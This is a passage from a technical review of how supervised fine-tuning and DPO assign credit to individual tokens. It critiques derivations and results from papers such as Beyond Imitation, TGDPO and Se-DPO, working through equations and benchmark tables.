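Add and subtract $V(s_t)$ in each term of the sum. The pieces $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ are the log-probabilities $\log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t)$ of the policy that belongs to $Q$. The remaining pieces, $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$, telescope to $V(x)$ because the value after the last token is zero, and this cancels the $-V(x)$ at the end:

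$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

That is the SFT objective. We can check this on the four responses. With rewards of $\ln 6$, $\ln 2$, 0 and 0 and an entropy bonus, the value of the prompt is $\ln(6+2+1+1) = \ln 10$. The demonstration AA contributes $\ln 6 - \ln 10 = \ln 0.6$, and its SFT term is also $\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.75 = \ln 0.6$.

The equivalence is correct, and Li, Vu and colleagues are right that the trained model contains a token-level reward. But the objective depends on $Q$ only through the policy, so SFT doesn't determine which of the token-level rewards that differ by potential shaping is the right one. The model contains the whole class of these interchangeable rewards.

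### Two results that do not carry over

*Beyond Imitation* backs the use of this reward with a bound. Write $\rho_\pi$ for the occupancy of a policy, the expected number of times that it visits each state and picks each token there. Let $\hat r(\pi)$ be the reward that best separates the demonstrator from $\pi$, and $r^*$ the reward at the solution. Then

$$\|\hat r(\pi) - r^*\| \le \frac{1}{\mu}\, \|\rho_\pi - \rho_{\text{dem}}\|_*,$$

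where $\mu$ measures how strongly the regulariser $\psi$ curves (the two norms are dual to each other). Li, Vu and colleagues conclude that learning the reward is at least as stable as learning the policy.

The bound requires $\mu > 0$, but the equivalence with SFT has no curved regulariser, so $\mu = 0$ and the right-hand side is infinite. If the policy picks a token less often than the demonstrator does, an unregularised search over rewards can increase its objective without limit by scaling up that token's reward, so $\hat r(\pi)$ doesn't exist.

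Another problem with the proof is that it assumes the policy at the solution matches the demonstrator exactly. The optimality condition for the reward then requires $r^*$ to minimise $\psi$, whatever the demonstrations contain. If $\psi$ is a squared penalty, $r^*$ is zero everywhere, and the best policy for a zero reward under an entropy bonus produces random text. A strongly curved regulariser is therefore incompatible with exact matching, except by coincidence. The same steps give a valid bound if the occupancy of the regularised solution replaces that of the demonstrator, but that bound applies to a different training method.

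A second guarantee concerns reinforcement learning on the recovered reward. If an update raises the total of the recovered reward by $m$, the total of the true reward rises by at least $m - 2H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is now the maximum length and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error at any token in any state, including states that no demonstration visited. Responses in the experiments could be up to 1,024 tokens long. At that length, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bound guarantees no improvement in the true reward unless $m$ exceeds about 20.

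Nor can the recovered reward improve the model by itself. Suppose that one takes $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the reward and trains a new policy $q$ with the entropy bonus from the derivation. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big] + H(q) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}),$$

which is largest at $q = \pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The best policy for the reward is the model that supplied it. Any improvement has to come from changing the reward or from changing the bonus, and the experiments in *Beyond Imitation* do both.

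### A reward made from training progress

The reward that Li, Vu and colleagues actually used is

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is a checkpoint of the same model halfway through SFT. It is a log-ratio reward with the half-trained model as the reference. A token scores well if the second half of training made it more likely.

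Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability removes a bias towards short answers. Log-probabilities are never positive, so under $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone an additional token can lower the reward but never raise it. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token answer scores about −14 and a 200-token answer about −139.

The subtraction also changes the target. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for leaving $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{half}})^{1/\lambda}$, which extends the change from the half-trained model to the finished one. If the half-trained model gives the four responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.25, 0.175 and 0.175, and the finished one gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, then $\lambda = 1$ raises the probability of AA from 0.6 to 0.77. In the experiments the weight of the penalty was 0.00001. A penalty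 this weak puts the optimum very far from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, so the small learning rate, the clipping of updates and the length of the run must have kept the policy near its start.

The data were 100,000 prompts with demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public collection in which language models wrote many of the answers. Four base models went through SFT on this data. They were then trained on the same prompts with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a response and changes each token's log-probability in proportion to the reward credited to it. One version gave each token's reward at that token, and a control gave the same total at the end of the response. GPT-4o compared the results with those of the SFT model on three sets of prompts, with a score of 50 meaning no difference. MT-Bench is a separate score from 1 to 10.

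| Per token / all at the end | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench (SFT alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 / 57.9 | 62.5 / 60.3 | 62.7 / 60.8 | 6.01 / 5.96 (5.74) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 / 55.9 | 55.2 / 54.6 | 59.8 / 54.0 | 7.29 / 7.09 (6.83) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 / 46.6 | 60.7 / 49.8 | 59.3 / 47.3 | 5.65 / 5.14 (5.23) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 / 65.6 | 58.9 / 58.0 | 66.8 / 64.5 | 5.54 / 5.48 (5.32) |

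Two other methods that also use only demonstrations did a little worse on most measures. SPIN, which trains the model to tell the demonstrations from its own answers, scored between 55.2 and 58.6 on AlpacaEval, and GSIL, a form of self-imitation, scored between 56.2 and 60.3.

Without the half-trained checkpoint, the AlpacaEval win rates fell to 49.8 (Llama), 46.6 (Qwen), 44.5 (Mistral) and 50.6 (Gemma). So $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone either didn't help or did harm, as expected from the argument about its best policy, and the whole gain came from subtracting the checkpoint's term. A checkpoint near the middle of training worked best, because an early one differs from the finished model in too many ways and a late one differs too little to leave much to reward.

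Another ablation put the value terms back into the reward, reading them from the logits. This lowered AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 7.1 points, but the result is hard to interpret. The paper's formula for this variant has no half-trained checkpoint, so by the paper's own algebra its expected gradient should equal that of $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone. Yet on Llama the variant scored 58.8 and $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone scored 49.8. Either the variant did keep the checkpoint, or the value after the last token wasn't zero in practice.

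Li, Vu and colleagues also show the credit each token receives in a wage problem, in which someone earns \$10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that for 5 more. They edited a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and again at the wrong total, and it changed little elsewhere. Like the edited Reddit summary in *From r to Q*, this is a single example made by hand. A wrong digit in arithmetic is also very improbable, so the example can't show whether the reward detects errors or just improbable tokens.

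### Does it matter when the reward arrives?

It is tempting to read the table as a demonstration that token-level credit beats sequence-level credit. But in plain REINFORCE the two versions have the same expected gradient. If the whole reward arrives at the end, every token's log-probability gradient is multiplied by the full total, $\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k$. If the rewards arrive token by token, token $t$ is multiplied only by what follows from it, $\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$. The difference is the reward earned before position $t$, and the text so far fixes that amount. For any multiplier that the text so far fixes, the average over the next token is zero:

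$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

To first order, then, the only benefit of rewarding each token is a moderate reduction in variance. If the token rewards were independent and equally noisy, the variance of the multiplier would halve on average over the response, because each token's multiplier would no longer include noise from the rewards before it. The practical algorithm adds clipping and other stabilising steps that break the exact equality, but nothing suggests that this improves credit assignment.

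On three of the four models, the AlpacaEval gap between the token-level and end-reward versions is 1.1 to 2.7 points. The paper gives no error bars, and with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The gap on Mistral is 14.4 points, but rewarding only at the end left that model worse than SFT alone, which looks more like an unstable run than a policy that learned the wrong behavior. All four models shared one set of hyperparameters, with one sampled response per prompt, which is a noisy setting. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that token-level rewards help most when the base model has not fitted the demonstrations well. Training the end-reward version with larger batches would test that explanation against the simpler one, noise.

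Discounting did change the target, and it hurt. Win rates were highest without it for every model, over discount factors from 0.93 to 1.

### The route through total variation

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive SFT in another way. They look for the policy whose occupancy is closest to the demonstrator's, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They measure closeness with an f-divergence, a distance that applies a function $f$ to the ratio of two probabilities. They then use the conjugate function $f^*(t) = \max_u\,[ut - f(u)]$ to rewrite the problem as a search for a reward. If $f^*(t) = t$, the same telescoping as before turns the problem into SFT. They list this conjugate for total variation distance and conclude that SFT minimises total variation.

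For total variation, $f(u) = \tfrac12 |u - 1|$, and its conjugate at $t$ is the maximum of $ut - f(u)$ over ratios $u \ge 0$. When $t$ is between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, the maximum is at $u = 1$ and equals $t$. When $t$ is larger than $\tfrac12$, the line $ut$ grows faster than $f(u)$ and the maximum is infinite. When $t$ is below $-\tfrac12$, the maximum is at $u = 0$ and equals $-\tfrac12$. So the conjugate equals $t$ only between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Raising a demonstrated token's reward above $\tfrac12$ would therefore bring no further gain, but SFT has no such limit. The paper's general derivation restricts the reward to the appropriate range, but the step to SFT drops the restriction.

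Inverting the formula shows that the divergence whose conjugate is the identity for every $t$ is $f(u) = \max_t\, t(u-1)$. It is zero if $u = 1$ and infinite otherwise, so the model must match the demonstrator exactly. IQ-Learn without a regulariser reduces to the same requirement. The two papers therefore prove nearly the same theorem, IQ-Learn with an entropy bonus and the other with a reference model.

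Wang and colleagues rightly stress that the reference model has no effect on the gradient of their final objective, because it enters only as $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the demonstration, which is a constant. Exact matching explains this, since a penalty cannot influence the result if the policy must copy the demonstrator. They infer that SFT needs some other restraint and propose a lower learning rate.

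They tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with SFT on 200,000 chat demonstrations and then DPO on comparisons. They lowered the SFT learning rate from the usual 0.00002 to 0.000005 for Llama and 0.000001 for Mistral, and kept the DPO settings fixed. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO rose from 17.3 to 19.4 for Llama and from 15.6 to 21.5 for Mistral. Before DPO, the SFT models had gained one point or less. With SimPO, another method for training on comparisons, Llama's win rate rose from 23.5 to 28.5, but Mistral's Arena-Hard score fell from 22.6 to 14.9.

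Lowering the learning rate is useful practical advice, but it doesn't depend on the derivation, since anyone worried about drift from the base model would try smaller steps. The higher-rate models were also public checkpoints from another team, so the learning rate may not be the only difference. A more direct test replaced the SFT loss with objectives from two other divergences, in which the log-ratio to the reference model does affect the gradient. After DPO, Mistral scored 23.1 and 23.6 with these objectives, compared with 21.5 with the standard SFT loss, and Llama scored 20.1 and 19.6, compared with 19.4. Before DPO, most of the models trained with the new objectives were slightly weaker than the standard SFT models.

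Wang and colleagues also alternated SFT and DPO for four rounds of each. The length-corrected win rate rose from 4.9 to 8.1 after the first DPO round, fell to 4.6 after the next SFT round, rose to 11.9 after the second DPO round, and fell to 4.8 after the SFT round that followed. This pattern is expected from a loss that is lowest when the model copies the demonstrator exactly, because such a loss pulls the model towards the same token probabilities wherever it starts.

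### Adding a regulariser back

What happens if the regulariser stays in? Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for one convenient choice. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\Big[ -\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \big( \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s') \big)^2 \Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\lambda = 0$ this is SFT. The expression inside the square is the reward of the demonstrated token, so the extra term keeps those rewards small. It also puts the free constants in the logits to work, because $V$ comes from the logits and different constants now give different losses.

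The extra term influences the policy only where demonstrations share a prefix or states share parameters, as states always do in a neural network. If every prompt had one demonstration and every state had its own parameters, one could work backwards from the end and choose $V$ to make the square zero for any policy.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the two losses on mathematics, summarisation and translation, using models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The regularised loss improved task performance slightly and the diversity of answers more. It also reduced overfitting on the smallest training sets. It increased the time for an update of the largest model from 1,031 to 1,355 milliseconds.

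They then tested whether the learned rewards were higher for better answers. For each answer the model produced, they added up the token rewards and correlated the total with a task metric. On summarisation, the rank correlation with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, was 0.64 for the regularised method and −0.05 for plain SFT. The figures were 0.43 and −0.05 on translation, using the standard metric, and 0.17 and −0.02 on school mathematics. The regularised method had an advantage in this test because a tenth of its training examples came from the model itself and served as examples of low reward.

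These numbers seem to count against the idea that SFT learns a usable reward, but part of the failure may come from how the reward was calculated. Wulfmeier and colleagues computed rewards from the raw logits. Without discounting, an answer's total reward then includes the free constant at the prompt, which would weaken correlations across many prompts. The difference between two checkpoints' log-probabilities, which *Beyond Imitation* uses as the reward, doesn't include this constant. None of these papers includes the same correlation test for that reward.

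### Changing how much each token counts

Weighting the tokens is one remedy if the trouble is that SFT pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a weight by rewriting the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. In this version, the model samples its own responses and receives a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The SFT gradient equals the policy gradient for this reward, divided by the model's probability of the demonstration. Wu and colleagues regard the division as a defect because it multiplies the policy gradient by an enormous factor when the demonstration is improbable.

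The rewriting is correct, but the concern about the large factor is overstated, because the factor exactly offsets how rarely the model would sample the demonstration, and the push on any logit never exceeds 1. The proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which the gradient treats as a constant. This changes the push on the demonstrated token's logit from $1 - \pi$ to $\pi(1 - \pi)$. The push drops from 0.5 to 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, and from 0.99 to about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, so the model barely learns from tokens it finds very unlikely. In effect, DFT maximises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms.

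After training on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% over five benchmarks with DFT and 18.0% with SFT, up from 15.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 11.0% with DFT and 6.3% with SFT, up from 1.0%. Weighting by the probability of the whole solution instead of each token gave the 1.5B model an average of 15.8%, no better than before training, because such probabilities are so close to zero that almost no training signal remains. Rescaling them with a geometric mean raised the average to 17.2%.

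DFT weights each token by the model's confidence alone, so it treats an unusual comma and an equally improbable fact the same way. If a model gives "1969" a probability of 0.05 and strongly favours "1959", SFT pushes it towards "1969" with a strength of 0.95, and DFT with a strength of 0.05. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT leaves with the lowest probabilities are mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, which would fit the view that imitation wastes effort on filler. Some of the gain in mathematics may also come from sharper distributions, because the evaluation sampled at full randomness, where a model that spreads its probability widely makes more mistakes.

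Li, He and colleagues tested DFT against three later schemes on three Qwen models. ProFit ignores tokens below a probability threshold, EAFT reduces the weight where the model confidently predicts a different token, and TALR adapts the weights to protect general abilities. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT averaged 32.8 in mathematics, compared with 28.2 for TALR, 26.9 for ProFit, 14.4 for EAFT and 15.5 for plain SFT. DFT also scored highest of these methods in mathematics on the other two models. In code generation on Qwen3-4B, however, all four schemes scored below plain SFT's 45.7, and DFT scored lowest at 40.0.

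All these weights are zero or positive. Li, He and colleagues point out that such a weight can only rescale the contrast between the demonstrated token and its alternatives, never reverse it. Their method, SCALE, runs ordinary SFT, then learns how strongly to apply the resulting change at each token, allowing negative strengths. It selects these strengths using the model's own certainty rather than evidence from the demonstrator. SCALE averaged 37.8 on the same mathematics benchmarks, but that score comes from the best of 42 settings, chosen on those benchmarks.

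## What does a comparison of two responses say about single tokens?

A comparison provides one judgement about two complete responses, whereas a demonstration provides a target at every position. The loss therefore has to spread the judgement over all the tokens in both responses, and DPO spreads it evenly.

### From two rewards to two sums

By the log-ratio identity, the reward of a response is the soft value of the prompt plus the sum of the response's token log-ratios. For a preferred response $y_w$ of $T_w$ tokens and a rejected response $y_l$ of $T_l$ tokens, the difference in reward is

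$$\Big[V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}\Big] - \Big[V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\Big].$$

$V(x)$ occurs in both brackets and cancels, leaving the margin $m$, a difference between two sums of token log-ratios. The Bradley-Terry model converts $m$ into a predicted preference probability of $\sigma(m)$, and DPO minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$.

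The DPO paper derives this same loss for whole responses, so calling DPO a token-level method does not change the training. The soft values cancel only when both responses answer the same prompt. If the prompts differed, the difference between their soft values would remain in the loss, and nobody can compute it.

### The push on each token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, write the gradient of the loss compactly, as $-\sigma(-m)$ times the gradient of $m$. Written out by token, training moves the parameters in the direction

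$$\beta\, \sigma(-m) \Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla \log \pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla \log \pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l) \Big].$$

Every token of the preferred response has the same positive weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, and every token of the rejected response has the negative of that weight. The first sum is the SFT gradient for the preferred response, and the second is the SFT gradient for the rejected response with its sign flipped. The reference model affects only the size of the step, through $m$. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so $m = 0$ and the weight is $0.5\beta$ for every pair. The weight falls to $0.12\beta$ when the model ranks a pair correctly with $m = 2$, and rises to $0.88\beta$ when it ranks the pair wrongly with $m = -2$.

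Equal weights on the log-probabilities don't produce equal gradients on the logits, because the gradient with respect to a token's own logit also contains the factor $1 - \pi$, as in SFT.

The two accounts of the Moon landing that differ only in the year have identical tokens and states up to the year. Each log-ratio in this shared opening is added once and subtracted once in $m$, so the opening contributes exactly zero to $m$ and its gradient in any network. A demonstration of the correct account, by contrast, would have trained every token of the opening.

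At the fork, where the responses first differ, the model gives "1969" a probability of 0.6, "July" 0.3 and "1959" 0.1, as before. Ignoring the weight common to both responses, the preferred response pushes these three logits by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and the rejected response pushes them by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The total is +1 for "1969", zero for "July" and −1 for "1959". Unlike SFT, the comparison does not change the logit of "July", because the difference between two log-probabilities in the same state equals the difference between their logits.

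After the fork, the two accounts continue with the same words but in different states. If each state had its own parameters, training would raise the probability of every later word after "1969" and lower it after "1959", even though the annotators objected to none of those words. But a neural network uses the same parameters for both versions. If the year hardly affects how the network predicts the rest of the text, the gradients for each later word nearly cancel between the two versions. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the year, so parameter sharing itself concentrates the credit on the edit when a pair differs by a small edit.

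Most training pairs, however, consist of whole responses sampled independently, which tend to diverge within a few words. After that, the tokens in one response have no counterparts in the other to cancel against, so sound sentences in the rejected response get the same negative weight as its errors.

### Two policies that fit one comparison

Even a perfect fit to a comparison does not determine how credit is divided between tokens. In the earlier example, responses have two tokens, each A or B, the reference is uniform, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose that six out of seven annotators prefer AA to BB. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a preference of 6/7, which requires a margin of $\ln 6 \approx 1.792$. Policy 1 reaches this margin with the first token alone, and Policy 2 with the second token alone.

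| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A first) | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0.764 |
| P(A after A) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| P(B after B) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.336 |
| Log-ratios of AA | 0.539, 0 | 0, 0.588 | 0.424, 0.222 |
| Log-ratios of BB | −1.253, 0 | 0, −1.204 | −0.749, −0.397 |
| Margin of AA over BB | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| Predicted preference for AA over AB | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
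| Predicted preference for AB over BA | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The loss cannot distinguish these policies, nor any of the infinitely many others with the same margin. A thousand more annotators comparing AA with BB would only fix the margin more precisely. (If all of them agreed, even the margin would be open, since the loss would keep falling as it grew.)

The last column shows where training ends if it starts at the reference, takes very small steps and gives every state its own logits. About 65% of the margin comes from the first token, a split that reflects the optimiser rather than the annotators. At the first token, where the responses fork, both act on the same two logits, so the push starts out twice as strong as on the second tokens. In a pair of 300-token responses, the fork is one position among hundreds, so the stronger push there matters little.

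### How further comparisons narrow it down

The two policies differ sharply on AB and BA, so asking annotators to compare those responses would rule out at least one of the policies. Determining a policy completely takes three comparisons, one for each of its free numbers. Comparing AA with AB determines only the second-token probabilities after a first A, as before, and comparing BA with BB determines them after a first B. Once both are known, comparing AA with BB determines the first-token probabilities.

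In longer text, pairs that diverge late isolate a few token choices in the same way. If two 300-token responses share their first 290 tokens, the comparison constrains at most the last ten log-ratios of each response. A developer could collect such pairs by cutting a response off, sampling two continuations and asking which is better. If the cut comes just before a suspected error, the preference directly concerns how the model should continue from there.

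Common datasets contain little of this. For the experiments on token weights described below, the model being trained wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst, which gave about 60,000 pairs, one per prompt. The ambiguity of the two-policy example therefore remains in full on any single prompt, and only information from other prompts can reduce it.

In a simplified model, the credit of a token is a weighted sum of features that the network recognises, such as "is a comma" or "is a figure that contradicts the source". The margin is then the same weighted sum of the differences in how often each feature occurs in the two responses, and fitting the comparisons becomes an ordinary logistic regression on those differences. Suppose that contradictory figures occur 300 times in the rejected responses of a dataset and 50 times in the preferred ones, while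 commas occur 10,000 times in each. Fitting pushes the credit of each comma as strongly as that of each wrong figure, but across the dataset the pushes on commas average out while those on wrong figures accumulate.

Credit can also go to the wrong features, because a regression cannot separate features that always occur together. If the responses that careful annotators prefer happen to contain more bullet points, bullet points get credit even if no annotator cared about them. A model that cannot recognise contradictions has no feature for them, so training spreads the penalty over whatever surface features accompany them. Real log-ratios are more constrained than in this sketch, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, but credit still spreads between prompts to the extent that the network represents them as similar.

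### Does useful token credit emerge?

The best-known sign that comparing two responses can teach a model about single tokens is the edited job-offer summary from Rafailov and colleagues. The token rewards there are log-ratios between the DPO model and the SFT model from which it started. Even after the false salary has made the text wrong, the model gives ordinary values to the correct words that follow and then separately gives a low value to "management position". Rafailov and colleagues hope that this indicates an ability to combine lessons from different training examples. Their appendix adds a summary of a post about running with an invented "busted knee" and a summary of a question about cameras with a misplaced "iPhone". In all three cases the model also ranked the correct summary higher.

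Rafailov and colleagues ask for larger studies. The edits make the task easier than ordinary credit assignment, since most of the text in each pair is identical. A false salary is also improbable text, like the wrong digit in the wage problem. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes some of that effect, but any training that makes a model more confident will lower the probability of improbable tokens relative to the reference, whether or not they are false. Replacing "38k" with something equally unexpected but correct would separate the effect of falsehood from that of improbability.

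Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token credit while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 pairs. At 15 checkpoints, they computed the token log-ratios of 200 fixed samples and ranked the tokens by absolute log-ratio. Of the top 20% of tokens at an early checkpoint, 56% were still in the top 20% at a late one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The early ranking therefore contained some lasting information, but nearly half of the tokens that first looked important dropped out.

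Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement for the token weights that their own method learns. The early weights had a correlation of 0.493 with the final ones, and the top fifths overlapped by only 33.6%. The correlation then rose to 1.0, because the last checkpoint is compared with itself. They take the gradual stabilisation as a sign that a problem others had reported with the log-ratios, which can give high importance to punctuation and line breaks, is limited to early training. But a ranking can stabilise without being correct, so testing their explanation would require labels for the tokens that actually made a response better or worse.

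They also measured how much each log-ratio fluctuated over the second half of training. The fluctuations were larger where the reference model was less certain of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. When many continuations are plausible, small changes in the model easily shift their probabilities, so a large log-ratio there is weaker evidence than an equally large one where the reference model was nearly certain.

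### Replacing equal weights

If a trained model already contains token credit, developers can feed it back into the loss. The general form is

$$m_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} c_t^w\, \hat r_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} c_t^l\, \hat r_t^l,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the log-ratio reward of a token under the policy in training and $c_t$ is its weight. Setting every weight to one gives DPO. If the weights count as constants in the gradient, each token's log-probability gets a push of $\beta\,\sigma(-m_c)\,c_t$, with a minus sign in the rejected response. (A method can work on tokens without doing this. The one that Zeng and colleagues propose keeps the equal-weight sums and adds a term for how far the policy's next-token distribution has moved from the reference at each position.)

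Unequal weights have a theoretical price. By the log-ratio identity, a weighted sum of log-ratios equals

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\, r(s_t,a_t) - c_1 V(x) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (c_{t-1} - c_t)\, V(s_t).$$

When the weights are equal, the last sum is zero and the prompt's value cancels between the two responses. Otherwise, soft values of intermediate states remain wherever neighbouring weights differ. These generally don't cancel, because the two responses pass through different states.

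Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) face another form of this difficulty in *TGDPO*, where a leftover term $\delta$ contains one normalising constant per position. They drop $\delta$, arguing that it doesn't depend on the policy and that $\sigma$ is increasing, so a policy that maximises $\sigma(m_c + \delta)$ also maximises $\sigma(m_c)$. This argument holds for a single pair on which all annotators agree. If only six out of seven favour the chosen response, the best fit has $m_c + \delta = \ln 6$, and dropping $\delta$ produces a different policy, with $m_c = \ln 6$. Dropping $\delta$ also changes the policy whenever several pairs compete for the same parameters. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such terms don't cancel and describe their loss as an approximation. Weighted losses therefore have to be justified by their empirical results.

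**TGDPO** takes its weights from a DPO model that has already finished training. If $\tilde r_t$ is the log-ratio reward of a token under that model, the weight is $1 + \alpha \tilde r_t$ in the preferred response and $1 - \alpha \tilde r_t$ in the rejected one, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The derivation requires $\alpha$ to be small enough to keep the weights positive, so training still pushes up a token with negative $\tilde r_t$ in the preferred response, only more weakly. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' statement that such a token would gradually lose probability. The weights also prevent tokens in the shared opening from canceling. A shared token has a net weight of $(1 + \alpha \tilde r_t) - (1 - \alpha \tilde r_t) = 2\alpha \tilde r_t$, so training pushes it further in the direction the earlier DPO model had moved it, although the comparison contains no information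 about it.

**Se-DPO** computes its weights from the model being trained and updates them at every step. For each token, a network with 65 parameters takes two inputs: the size of the token's current log-ratio and the reference model's entropy (its uncertainty) at that position. The network outputs a weight, and the method rescales the weights to average one within each response. For the first 4% of training, all weights are one because the log-ratios are still close to zero.

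A small optimisation problem justifies these weights. Suppose that each log-ratio equals a true credit $r_t^*$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$. Minimising the variance of the weighted sum, $\sum_t c_t^2 \sigma_t^2$, while holding $\sum_t c_t |r_t^*|$ constant gives $2 c_t \sigma_t^2 = \lambda |r_t^*|$ for some constant $\lambda$. The best weight is therefore proportional to $|r_t^*|/\sigma_t^2$, which is larger for strong and reliable credits. However, the true credit is unknown, so the method uses the current estimate instead. A token that happens to have a large log-ratio early on gets a larger weight and therefore a larger update, which can make its log-ratio larger still.

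*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) keeps the equal-weight loss and adds a penalty on some tokens in the rejected response. Each token's score measures how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference does. The threshold is the median score in the response plus a multiple of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. The penalty is the average score of the tokens above the threshold, and its strength increases during training. Unlike the DPO gradient, the penalty doesn't fade once the model ranks the pair correctly.

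The threshold has a weakness if the score is the log-ratio with negative values set to zero, one of the two options that Ji and Wan give. When more than half of the tokens in a rejected response have become less likely, which is the goal of DPO, the median and the deviation are both zero. Every token then passes the threshold, and the penalty applies to every token with a positive log-ratio, however small.

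The three methods disagree about which tokens deserve attention:

| Token | TGDPO | Se-DPO | TLRS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, large positive log-ratio | stronger push up | stronger push up | as in DPO |
| Preferred response, large negative log-ratio | weaker push up | stronger push up | as in DPO |
| Rejected response, large positive log-ratio | weaker push down | stronger push down | push down plus penalty |
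| Rejected response, large negative log-ratio | stronger push down | stronger push down | as in DPO |

The entries for Se-DPO follow its formula at equal entropy, but the learned network can deviate from it. The methods disagree most about tokens whose credit conflicts with the judgement of the whole response. If a rejected answer contains a correct, well-put sentence that the model has learned to favour, TGDPO protects the sentence, while TLRS-DPO treats it as a risk. Yet all three methods reportedly outperform DPO, so a higher benchmark score is poor evidence that a method has found the right tokens.

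### What the weighted methods gain

Zhu et al. and Zhao et al. used the same models and the same kind of data, with the reward models PairRM and ArmoRM as annotators. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard | DPO | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 | 43.9 / 34.3 | 47.2 / 42.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 | 42.5 / 40.5 | 50.6 / 43.3 |
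| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 | 35.8 / 25.4 | 34.2 / 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 | 43.0 / 30.7 | 44.4 / 29.6 |

The scores for DPO and TGDPO are identical in both papers to the last decimal, so Zhao and colleagues probably reused them. If so, the Se-DPO models may have been judged under slightly different conditions. For the two smaller models, Zhao and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters.

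TGDPO's most striking result came when Zhu and colleagues trained the Llama-3-8B model on PairRM data until the loss stopped falling. DPO dropped to 30.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.9 on Arena-Hard, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9 and 34.3. The published weighting formula does not easily explain this. With the settings used, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$, a token whose probability the earlier DPO model had raised a hundredfold would get a weight of only 1.023. Yet $\alpha$ clearly affected training, since the loss converged by step 50 with $\alpha = 2$ but took a full epoch with $\alpha = 0.5$. Perhaps the code scales the rewards more strongly than the formula does.

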